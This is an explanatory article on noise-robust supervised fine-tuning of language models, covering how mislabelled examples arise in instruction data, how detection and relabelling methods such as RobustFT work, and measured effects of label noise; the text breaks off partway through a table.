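# Noise-robust supervised fine-tuning: finding mislabelled examples and relabelling them from a clean reference set

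## What is a mislabelled example, and what can be done about one?

Noise-robust supervised fine-tuning adapts a language model to a task when some of the answers in the training data are wrong. After pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, a language model can continue almost any text. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on examples of the task, each pairing an instruction with a desired response, so that it learns to reproduce those responses. Ordinary SFT does not check whether the responses are right, so noise-robust methods add a check and limit or repair the damage from responses that fail it. RobustFT, introduced in *ROBUSTFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), compares each response with the model's own predictions and rewrites the suspect ones with the help of similar examples that passed.

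### How fine-tuning learns from a pair

The instruction may be an exam question and the response a single letter, or the instruction may ask for an essay and the response run to a thousand words. Either way the model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For an instruction $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the usual loss is the negative log-likelihood:

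$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. The loss is zero if the model gives every token of the response a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over many pairs.

This formula has no term for whether the label is correct. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a wrong answer key with a four-option question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions often used to test language models. The question asks for the name of a virus, such as influenza, that appears suddenly and spreads round the world. The options are A, epidemic; B, endemic; C, pandemic; and D, zoonotic. The right answer is C, but the key has B.

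Suppose a pretrained model gives C a probability of 0.90, A 0.05, B 0.04 and D 0.01. These probabilities come from a raw score for each option, and a training step moves the score of option $k$ in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k$$

where the first term is 1 for the option in the key and 0 for the others. With B in the key, B's score goes up by 0.96 units and C's goes down by 0.90. Had the key been right, C would have gone up by only 0.10. So the wrong letter pulls more than nine times as hard as the right one would have, simply because the model found it unlikely. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) derive this in *Beyond Log Likelihood*: under the standard loss the pull on the target token is $1 - p$, which is largest where the model's prior knowledge and the training data disagree most. The right answer also suffers directly. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the target forces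 its competitors down, as *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out.

### Labels, noise rate and two kinds of noise

A label is the response that the training data gives as correct, whether a class, an answer letter or free text. An example is mislabelled if its label is wrong, and the noise rate is the share of training examples that are mislabelled. Counting mislabelled examples is complicated by examples that have other faults. Gema and colleagues checked 100 of MMLU's virology questions and found that 33 had a wrong answer key and another 24 had a different fault, such as an unclear question, no correct option or several correct ones. For MMLU as a whole, they estimate that 1.42% of questions have a wrong key and 6.49% have a fault of any kind. Changing the answer letter can fix a wrong key, but not a question that makes no sense.

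Noise is random if the errors do not depend on the content of the example. An experimenter can produce it by randomly choosing 30% of the questions and replacing each key with a randomly chosen wrong letter. The virus question might then get A, B or D, and a question about contract law would be just as likely to get a wrong key. Systematic noise follows a pattern. If the B came from an annotator who confuses "endemic" with "pandemic", every question that depends on the distinction will have the same mistake. Noise is also systematic when most annotators choose the same wrong option on a hard question.

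Two datasets can therefore have the same noise rate but be very different to learn from. Randomly wrong letters conflict with one another, while systematically wrong ones are consistent and look like a rule. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared real mistakes by human annotators with synthetic errors and found that an image classifier memorised the human mistakes more easily. The paper's proposed explanation is that people mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, so their errors are tied to features that a network can learn.

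### Why free text is harder

Multiple-choice answers can be checked by comparing letters, but free-text answers can't be checked by matching, because correct ones may share few tokens. For example, "pandemic", "It's a pandemic" and a full sentence of explanation all answer the virus question correctly. The loss still treats each token in the training response as "an ideal and uniquely correct target" (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*). A response can therefore have a high loss because it is wrong, or merely because its wording is unlikely under the model.

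People have trouble identifying errors too. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) built *DONKII*, a benchmark of faulty instruction data, and remark that it is "not obvious what even constitutes an error" in such data. For one part of it, they took 300 examples from Alpaca, a dataset written by a language model, and paired each with a similar example from a corrected version. Three of the researchers then judged whether one of the two was clearly better because the other contained an error. They discussed the cases together and called an example erroneous only when all three agreed, which yielded 146 examples. Elsewhere in the project, they chose discussion over a majority vote because even expert annotators missed crucial details and revised their judgements.

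A long response can also be partly wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) draws on Havrilla and Iyer's distinction between a local mistake, such as one miscalculation, and a logical error that corrupts every later step. Language models tolerated large amounts of local error but were highly sensitive to even small amounts of logical error. "Mislabelled" is therefore an imprecise description of a long response. The loss has a separate term for each token, and a derivation with one mistake may still consist mostly of tokens worth learning from. Luo and colleagues say that methods for classification, which has a fixed list of labels, do not carry over to language models partly because text is open-ended.

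### Patterns first, exceptions later

Networks tend to learn some examples faster than others, which makes wrong labels easier to find. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained small image classifiers from 100 random starting points and checked them after one pass through the data. On real data, many examples were consistently right or wrong whatever the starting point, while examples in random data differed much less from one another. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise the rest afterwards.

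Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) saw the same thing in small language models in *Reason to Rote*. They trained a model from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, and in 5% of these they replaced the sum with a number wrong in every digit. By step 4,000 the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of the corrupted sums, though it had never seen their right answers. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong digits it had been trained on.

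*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that even in a simple linear classifier, correctly labelled examples dominate the updates at first and wrongly labelled ones dominate later. The $1 - p$ pull makes this intuitive. Correct examples that follow one rule push the weights in the same direction, so the model soon fits them and their pull fades. Fitting the other examples doesn't help the model fit a randomly wrong label, so that label keeps nearly its full pull until the model has memorised it.

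Many detection methods use the gap between the two phases. They assume that an example whose loss stays low is probably labelled correctly, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls the small-loss hypothesis, and they flag an example whose loss stays high as probably mislabelled. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) presents a method for reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts at a problem. If one answer becomes steadily more common among those attempts and differs from the label, the method replaces the label with that answer instead of only flagging the example.

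Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, but this order can reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic and found that they fitted the wrong labels first. Each update used the whole training set, which they suggest gives a noisy example a larger share of the signal. A three-layer network on handwritten digits behaved the same way. Du and colleagues themselves mention grokking, in which a network memorises its training data first and finds the general rule much later. None of these networks was pretrained. A 2022 study by Tänzer and colleagues, summarised in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), is more relevant here. It found that the pretrained language model BERT, when fine-tuned on noisy data, went through a fitting phase and a settling phase before it memorised.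 It seems reasonable to expect the usual order in fine-tuning, at least for random noise. I would expect it much less with systematic noise, since a recurring mistake is itself a pattern. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) notes that methods built on the learning order often do better on random noise than on realistic noise.

How much a model can memorise also depends on how much of it can change during training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them. Earlier studies found that LoRA and similar methods withstand label noise better than full fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* attributes this to the matrices' limited room for memorising exceptions.

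### Keep, drop, give less weight or relabel

A developer with a suspect example has four choices, and a formula from Xie and colleagues covers them all. It describes the target that training moves the model's probabilities towards:

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1 - \gamma)\,\tilde{\pi}$$

Here $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the label, $\tilde{\pi}$ is another distribution over the options, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the trust placed in the label. Each score now moves in proportion to $Q_k - p_k$. Keeping the example means $\gamma = 1$. If $\tilde{\pi}$ is the model's own current prediction, the second term does not move the scores, so $\gamma$ acts as a weight on the example, and $\gamma = 0$ drops it. Relabelling to C sets $\gamma = 0$ and puts all of $\tilde{\pi}$ on C. With the probabilities assumed earlier for the virus question, the four choices give the following results.

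| Choice | Movement of B (the key) | Movement of C (pandemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | +0.96 | −0.90 |
| Give half weight | +0.48 | −0.45 |
| Drop | 0 | 0 |
| Relabel to C | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Keeping every example is plain fine-tuning, which is defensible at low noise rates. Du and colleagues found that their models memorised the wrong sums in the training data but still added unseen numbers almost perfectly. The models' middle layers also still computed the correct answers to the corrupted sums. However, the noise rates in those experiments ranged from 2% to 10%, and the researchers expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the rate rises.

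Dropping a mislabelled example stops the harm but also loses the question, which matters most when examples are scarce. Giving the example less weight is a compromise that doesn't require a separate detector. One popular way to do this is to replace the standard loss, $-\log p$, with $-p$; *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) treats both as widely used losses. The change multiplies the pull by $p$, so the pull of the wrong B is about 0.04 instead of 0.96. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, its average score over five benchmarks was 22.7 with the standard loss and 36.5 with $-p$. The two losses performed about equally on medical questions, and the standard loss did better on a type of text puzzle absent from pretraining.

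That reversal shows a problem with every method that treats surprising labels as suspect. A low probability can mean that the label is doubtful or, as Xie and colleagues stress, that the model lacks knowledge that fine-tuning should supply. The movements in the table would be the same if the true answer were B and the model were mistaken. In that case, halving the example's weight would only slow the model's learning, but relabelling would do worse by training the model on its own mistake. Relabelling is the only one of the four choices that can either correct a wrong label or add a new error to the data.

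### Trusted and presumed-clean reference sets

The success of relabelling therefore depends heavily on where the new label comes from. A reference set is a group of examples that a method treats as correct and uses to relabel the others. In a trusted set, people have verified the labels, which can be laborious. When Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU questions, 14 experts went through 5,700 of them, tracing the original source where they could. Even verified labels can be disputed. In five error-prone subjects, agreement among three annotators on whether a question was faulty ranged from 0.64 to 1.0 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

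A presumed-clean set takes far less work to build because an automatic test selects its examples, but it may still contain errors. RobustFT uses this kind of reference set. It includes an example when the label is consistent with the model's own predictions, and no person checks the result. If the model also answers "endemic" to the virus question, the wrong label passes the test and can then be used to help relabel other questions.

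## How do errors get into instruction-tuning data?

Some errors in instruction data come from older datasets. Developers made the first instruction datasets by converting existing collections, such as exam questions or labelled sentences. They used templates to turn each example into an instruction and kept its label as the desired response, even if the label was wrong. For later datasets, people or language models wrote the instructions and responses from scratch. Luo and colleagues attribute wrong labels to annotation errors, inconsistent processing and hallucination, which is fluent but false output from a language model. Annotation tools, which label text by rule or lookup, are a fourth source. Errors from some sources follow more of a pattern than others, which affects how hard they are to detect.

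### Human annotators

Sometimes an annotator doesn't know the answer. More than 5,000 people wrote responses for Dolly, a widely used instruction dataset. *Discover Bad Data/Responses in any LLM/Human-Written Dataset*, a tutorial for Cleanlab's error-detection software, includes a Dolly response that names Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil (it is Brasília). Another Dolly instruction asks for seven animals to be sorted into mammals and reptiles, although two of them are a cockroach and a caterpillar. The annotator called both reptiles and typed "snack" for "snake". The typo is a random slip, but the insect error comes from the instruction, which would have caused trouble for any annotator who followed it because neither category fits an insect.

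The best recent measurements come from text-to-SQL data, where each example pairs a question about a database with a query in SQL, the standard database language. For *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026), SQL experts checked about 2,500 random training examples from BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL dataset. They found a wrong query in 52.1% of the examples and at least one error, including errors in the question or its accompanying hint, in 61.1%. A corrected query had to return a different result from the original, so purely stylistic changes to a query did not count.

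Many of the mistakes are systematic noise, meaning that they recur from question to question. For example, a query meant to find the movies with the most ratings returns one title even if several are tied. Another query, meant to count the male users who posted a popular tweet, counts a user once for every popular tweet he posted.

Annotators who lack expertise also repeat their errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a BIRD question that asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 to 12. The annotated query ranks the schools by "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten, and two more questions about the same database contain the same confusion. Five questions about Formula 1 leave out drivers with the status "+1 Lap" or similar, because the annotator didn't know that these drivers had finished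 the race one or more laps behind the leader. The most common problem, present in 58% of the faulty examples, was a poor understanding of the database.

Poor documentation can spread an error too. The description of the schools database marks one column as not useful, but that column separates schools from school districts. Five queries about schools omit it. In other cases the question is unclear. One asks for the "doctor's diagnosis" when two tables have a diagnosis column, and the annotator has no way to tell which to use.

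How many errors an audit finds depends heavily on the auditors. SQL experts from the company Arcwise found errors in 161 of 498 BIRD development questions. Jin and Zhu rechecked the same questions with the help of an AI agent that runs test queries, and raised the count to 263, or 52.8%. *SALUS* (2026) reports a rate of 34.0% for 200 questions drawn at random from the full development set. These errors remained even though BIRD's creators had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review. Experts also make mistakes when correcting errors. In Zhu and Choi's project, 16.2% of the first corrections failed a second expert's check. A published error rate is therefore best read as the share of examples that a particular group judged wrong by its own criteria.

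The effect of fatigue is harder to isolate. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) asked three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, to label 3,565 tweets by sentiment. Agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the annotators gave the same label in longer and longer runs, which the researchers interpret as labelling without much thought. Speed doesn't explain the decline, because the annotators sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still stable.

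Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. However, the annotators also spread the later batches over the longest periods, so the effects of tiredness, changing standards and university deadlines are difficult to separate. Disagreement also doesn't measure the error rate, since three people can agree on a wrong label. The study does show that careless labels are not random and are likely to fall between some classes more than others. Annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" 1,448 times and "positive" with "neutral" only 420 times.

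### The same sentences labelled in five ways

Error rates from different datasets are hard to compare, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024), in *NoiseBench*, avoided this problem by collecting several sets of labels for the same 5,885 sentences from news articles. The task was named entity recognition, in which an annotator marks the names of people, organisations, places and other things, and gives each a type. They measured noise as

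$$\text{noise} = 1 - \frac{2C}{A + T}$$

where $A$ is the number of entities that the annotator marked, $T$ is the number really in the text, and $C$ is the number marked with the right boundaries and type. Crowd workers marked 7,188 entities, of which 5,352 were correct, while the text contained 9,685. That gives a noise level of 36.6%. The measure counts both missing and wrong entities, so it is not quite the share of mislabelled examples.

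| Source of the labels | Noise | Missed entity | Marked a non-entity | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 74.0% | 13.3% |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 61.9% | 10.2% | 16.0% | 11.9% |
| Knowledge-base matching | 31.3% | 65.4% | 10.5% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| Rules and other weak sources | 40.4% | 17.4% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 22.5% | 45.4% | 28.3% | 3.7% |

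The last four columns divide each source's errors by kind. Experts usually found the entity but sometimes gave it the wrong type, whereas crowd workers mostly overlooked entities. The crowd's noise would have dropped to 15.3% if the correct label had been chosen whenever at least one worker gave it. So for a large share of the errors, some worker was right but was outvoted by the majority. Voting tends to cancel out independent random slips but not oversights that workers share.

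Real errors are also more plausible than simulated ones. In a mention of a Swiss Grand Prix, crowd workers labelled "Swiss" as a place, while a program that produced random errors labelled "Grand Prix" as a place. During training, models memorised the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only after a delay. This is a problem for any detector that relies on a model learning correct labels before wrong ones.

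### Annotation tools

The third row of the table shows distant supervision, in which a program looks up names in a knowledge base, such as Wikidata, and labels every match. Any name missing from the knowledge base stays unlabelled, which explains why about two thirds of the errors are missed entities. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026) reports noise of 21% to 33% in such labels on four datasets. On BC5CDR, a collection of biomedical texts whose entities are chemicals and diseases, 90% of the errors were missed entities.

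Rules err in the opposite direction, by marking too many entities. The weak labels in the fourth row combine 16 sources, including rules, name lists and models trained on other text. One rule marks a person wherever a word appears in a list of first names. If the list contained "Jordan", the rule would label the country as a person in every sentence about it. With so many sources contributing labels, the program marked 10,640 entities, almost a thousand more than the text contains.

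A tool that works perfectly can also give a wrong label if its input is wrong. FOLIO is a dataset of short stories with conclusions, written both in English and in first-order logic, a formal notation for statements such as "every dog is an animal". Each example is labelled by whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown given the story. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba et al., 2026) compared these labels with an automatic solver's answers for the dataset's formulas. The two differed 18% of the time, mainly because of errors in the formulas. The researchers corrected only 8.4% of the labels, so replacing all the labels with the solver's answers would probably have made the dataset worse.

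Nearly all tool errors are systematic. A fixed rule or lookup makes the same mistake every time it is given the same input, whereas a person's judgment varies from day to day. The errors are consistent, so they are easy to fix in bulk once someone has found the faulty rule.

### Language models

Language models write whole instruction datasets as well as labels for existing text. Alpaca, whose 52,000 examples came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, includes a request for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The response correctly adds the numbers to get 34 and sets out to divide by 5, but gives 6.4 instead of 6.8. A checker that looked only at the method would pass this response. Another response summarises a newspaper article from its web address alone, though the model could not open the page.

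Brunello and colleagues examined MALLS, a dataset of about 28,000 pairs of English sentences and logical formulas written by GPT-4. They checked the first 100 examples of the test set, which MALLS's creators had described as checked by people, and found a wrong formula in 42. FOLIO, which people partly curated, had almost the same error rate, 42.5% of 275 examples. Faulty syntax, such as a mistyped symbol or unmatched brackets, accounted for 29 of the 117 wrong formulas in FOLIO but only 3 of the 42 in MALLS. The other 39 in MALLS were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, so a syntax checker would have accepted them. Two datasets can't establish a general rule, but this difference fits the common impression that language models make few clerical errors and many plausible mistakes.

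GPT-3.5's last place in the table above partly reflects an old model and a prompt with a single worked example, so it doesn't show that people label better than language models in general. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers manually checked annotations that mark and classify stretches of text. They judged 49.5% of the language models' annotations to be correct, and 45.3% of the people's. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimates that 6% to 21% of the labels in several existing datasets are wrong, and finds that language models' labels are about as good as those from traditional annotation, or better.

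Newer models do better on the same kind of news text, but their errors don't have one typical profile. In the 2026 entity-recognition study, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik used two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, with several prompting methods. "Basic" and "Schema" are fixed prompts, the second more complex, while EvoPrompt and DiZiNER refine the prompt over several rounds. Five of their twelve sets of labels show the range:

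| Text | Model and prompt | Noise | Missed entity | Marked a non-entity | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | gpt-oss, Schema | 15.0% | 27.2% | 16.1% | 28.5% | 28.2% |
| News | gpt-oss, EvoPrompt | 19.5% | 20.7% | 18.9% | 50.2% | 10.2% |
| News | gpt-oss, Basic | 24.9% | 17.0% | 43.1% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Biomedical | gpt-oss, DiZiNER | 27.0% | 53.5% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 33.9% |
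| Biomedical | Qwen3, DiZiNER | 30.4% | 49.3% | 33.4% | 0.6% | 16.7% |

On news text, changing the prompt shifted one model's errors from mostly marking non-entities to mostly giving entities the wrong type. On biomedical text, both models missed many entities, but Qwen3 marked far more false ones and gpt-oss more often misplaced the boundaries. The prompts may also have contributed to that difference, since DiZiNER's refinement can give each model a different final prompt. Because LLM labels have no single error profile, a developer designing a detector has to get the profile from a checked sample of the labels in question.

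These errors look largely systematic. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on a large model's labels and compared the two models' mistakes on new text. The large model had also gone wrong at about 79% of the places where the small model missed an entity, and at 55% of those where it assigned the wrong type. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because hard sentences are hard for both models. Arithmetic errors like the 6.4 follow a pattern in where they occur, since there must be something to calculate, but the wrong number itself may be close to arbitrary.

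### Processing

Converting a dataset into instruction-tuning data can introduce errors even when the original labels are correct. A script fills in the templates, shortens long prompts and writes out the responses, and a bug at any of these steps can damage thousands of examples. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found several such cases in Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks that researchers converted mostly from existing datasets. In one example, a passage explains how twins can have different fathers, but the response to a question asking whether this is possible is "No". In another task, the options are labelled A to D, but the response is "1". They also found empty responses and, in another converted collection called P3, prompts missing the passage needed to answer the question.

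To measure how common such errors were, they compared the tasks from before the final round of peer review with the current versions. Of the 1,613 tasks they could download, 455 had at least one changed response. The annotators then confirmed that in 17 tasks, about 1% of the total, at least 90% of the changed examples had been wrong. This underestimates the original problem because it leaves out errors the reviewers missed and tasks in which only some of the changes corrected an error.

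Processing errors are the most systematic. Weber-Genzel and colleagues observe that in converted datasets an error often affects a large proportion of a task's examples. The noise rate may then be 1% for the whole collection and close to 100% for one task. A single reversed answer looks odd beside similar questions with correct answers, but if a script has reversed every answer, the similar examples share the error and none looks odd. Truncation is less uniform because it damages only examples whose prompts exceed the length limit.

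### *DONKII*'s three datasets and six categories

*DONKII* lets researchers test detectors on errors from these sources. Its three parts differ in how natural the errors are. For P3, Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the tasks by how improbable their responses were under a model, inspected the 20 with the most improbable responses and fixed the faults they found. They then inserted similar faults so that they knew where each one was. In five tasks they emptied every response. In another fifteen, they damaged each example with 50% probability, by replacing its response with one written by the small model Llama-7B, cutting its prompt to half its length, or giving it the response from a different example. This part contains 12,237 damaged examples. Most of the damage is random within a task, which makes it easier to detect than natural errors usually are.

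The second part uses real mistakes from the 17 faulty tasks in Super-Natural Instructions, with up to 64 faulty examples from each, 585 in all. The third consists of 146 Alpaca examples that three researchers agreed were wrong after discussion. These were almost half of the Alpaca examples they judged, but they chose only examples that no longer appeared in the corrected version, so this proportion isn't an estimate for Alpaca as a whole. The researchers also followed guidelines to be lenient and treat doubtful cases as correct.

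From these examples they derived six categories of error:

| Category | Example | Number in the Alpaca part |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | The answer "1" when the options are A to D | 13 |
| Factual knowledge and mathematics | A mean of 6.4 for 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 | 14 |
| Noise | The word "NoInput" left in the input field | 77 |
| Underspecified input | Sorting fruit into three categories without naming them | 13 |
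| Model-modality mismatch | Asking a text-only model to identify a bird in a picture | 29 |
| Formatting | Missing spaces, as in "togotothe tidepool" | 0 |

"Noise" here means technical artifacts in the text, such as leftover markers or an instruction repeated in the response. The term is broader elsewhere in this field. Only 14 of the 146 Alpaca errors are false facts or bad arithmetic, the mistakes people usually mean by "hallucination". A method that checks only whether answers are true would miss most of the 146 errors.

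The categories of error also need different repairs. A wrong mean should be replaced with the correct number, while a yes-or-no task with reversed labels needs every label flipped. If an instruction asks for the average of some numbers but doesn't supply them, no number can be correct. Weber-Genzel and colleagues argue that the model should ask the user for the missing input instead of inventing it, so a suitable new label would be a question asking for the numbers.

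## How much do wrong labels harm a fine-tuned model?

Wrong labels can halve a fine-tuned model's accuracy or barely reduce it. The loss is often large when the label is a letter or a class name. Models trained on long worked solutions have improved a good deal even when every final answer in the training set was wrong.

### Letters and class names

Luo and colleagues added wrong answers to five training sets and fine-tuned three models on each with LoRA for two passes through the data. Besides MMLU, they used ARC (school science questions), PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research), Drop (passages with questions that often require arithmetic) and FPB (the sentiment of financial sentences). Each cell below gives the score of the untuned model, followed by its scores after plain fine-tuning at 30%, 50% and 70% noise.

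| Test | Llama-3.2 3B | Llama-3.1 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.9 → 55.0, 48.4, 38.3 | 65.3 → 59.5, 47.5, 37.3 | 70.3 → 63.6, 52.1, 40.3 |
| ARC | 72.4 → 66.1, 58.5, 42.9 | 82.7 → 70.7, 61.7, 47.5 | 90.2 → 77.9, 64.6, 55.0 |
| PubMedQA | 57.8 → 63.2, 49.2, 37.5 | 72.0 → 66.4, 36.7, 32.8 | 66.4 → 61.7, 39.8, 30.4 |
| Drop | 71.0 → 77.3, 73.7, 61.3 | 87.2 → 85.3, 78.6, 66.4 | 90.7 → 88.8, 80.5, 67.3 |
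| FPB | 39.9 → 56.2, 49.4, 31.3 | 75.5 → 79.7, 58.4, 34.9 | 83.1 → 88.1, 60.7, 35.6 |

Luo and colleagues report that 30% noise lowers Llama-3.1 8B's MMLU score from 65.3 to 59.5, a drop of 5.8 points, or 8.9% in relative terms. At 70% noise, the drop is 28 points, or 43% in relative terms.

These comparisons are with the untuned model, not with the same model fine-tuned on clean data, so they mix the benefit of fine-tuning with the harm of the noise. At 30% noise, six of the fifteen combinations still beat the untuned model, four of them with the smallest model. All three models improved on FPB, presumably because what they learned about the task from the correct labels outweighed the harm from the wrong ones. Only two combinations beat the untuned model at 50% noise, and none did at 70%.

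Comparing against the untuned score can therefore understate the harm. RobustFT scored 68.2 on MMLU at 30% noise, which suggests that the same training set could have improved Llama-3.1 8B. If so, the noise lowered the score from plain fine-tuning by closer to 9 points than 6.

The strongest of the three models lost the most to label noise. The models started 15 points apart on MMLU but ended within 3 points of one another at 70% noise. The damage was greatest in MMLU's knowledge-heavy subjects, such as history, healthcare and law.

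A little arithmetic shows how much random noise a model could withstand in principle. Suppose a question has $K$ options, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Across many similar questions, the right option is then the label with frequency $1-\varepsilon$, and each wrong option with frequency $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. The right option stays the most common one as long as

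$$\varepsilon < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

If errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, the correct label remains the most common until the noise rate reaches 75% with four options or 50% with two. Below that limit, a model that learned only the general pattern and always chose the most common label would lose no accuracy. Real models lose accuracy well before the limit. At 70% noise with four options, the correct letter appears 30% of the time and each wrong letter about 23%, so memorising some of the individual errors can easily make the model choose a wrong letter.

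### Wrong labels, typing errors and bad grammar

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* includes a clean baseline and covers GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), all small or old by current standards. The researchers corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with label noise, typing errors or grammar errors. For label noise, they reversed the sentiment of a review, replaced the answer to a reading question with another question's answer, or replaced a French translation with an unrelated French sentence. The typing and grammar errors went only into the input, in about 10% and 15% of its words, so the model still trained on the right response.

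The table gives accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the right answer) for reading questions, and BLEU (phrase overlap with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task | Model | Clean | Label noise 20% | Label noise 30% | Label noise 40% | Typing errors 40% | Grammar errors 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
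| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Reading | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Reading | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Reading | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

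Wrong labels caused nearly all the harm. Typing and grammar errors changed the score by less than three points in all cases but one, and in that case the score rose.

The two larger models translated almost as well as they did without noise, even though 40% of the French sentences were unrelated to the English. The formula above may explain this. A sentence has an enormous number of possible wrong translations, so $K$ is huge and the limit is close to 100%. Random wrong translations almost never match one another, so none is likely to displace the correct one. Sentiment has only two labels, so its limit is 50%, and at 40% noise Qwen2 did little better than chance.

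Llama-2's scores don't fall steadily as label noise increases. On sentiment it did better with 30% noise than with clean data, and on reading questions it did far worse at 30% than at 40%. Chance is a likelier cause than any benefit from noise, because the result of a single run can vary widely. The researchers repeated the sentiment run at 40% noise with three other random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, and got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. With clean labels, the same seeds gave between 94.0% and 94.5%.

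So noise made results worse on average and much less predictable, and a developer who fine-tunes only once might see no harm or a complete collapse. A single cell in such a table is therefore weak evidence. The trend in RobustFT's tests is more reliable, because scores in all fifteen series fall at every step as noise rises from 30% to 70%.

The harm also depends on which labels are wrong. GPT-2 scored 75.5% on sentiment when the reversed labels belonged to examples chosen for their influence on the model, compared with 82.3% when the examples were chosen at random. LoRA gave no protection in this test. GPT-2 scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, whereas earlier studies had found LoRA more robust.

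### Worked solutions with wrong answers

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer. Developers often fine-tune one model on traces written by another, and usually discard those that end in a wrong answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested whether the discarded traces are useless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on solutions to hard maths problems written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, using either 4,618 traces with right answers or about as many with wrong ones.

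The untuned model averaged 56.7 on four maths benchmarks. Fine-tuning on right traces raised the average to 66.3, while fine-tuning on wrong traces raised it to 63.1, a gain about two thirds as large. Most of the difference between the two fine-tuned models came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. They scored 40.0 and 30.0 on it, a gap of three problems.

The researchers then damaged the correct traces by replacing digits with random ones, which produces statements like "1+1=3". The average was 64.2 with half of the digits replaced and 62.0 with 70% replaced, but it fell to 2.7 when they replaced every digit. The limit for random noise fits this drop well. A random digit is correct one time in ten, so at 70% replacement the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit 7%. At 100% replacement, all ten digits are equally common, so the traces contain no information about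 which digit is correct. The noise rate is then 90%, which is the limit for ten options.

Disrupting the order of the steps did more harm. Li and colleagues divided the thinking part of each trace into steps, then shuffled some steps, deleted some or replaced some with steps from other traces. They didn't change the written solution at the end, so every final answer was still right.

| Share of steps changed | Shuffled | Deleted | Replaced from other traces |
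|---|---|---|---|
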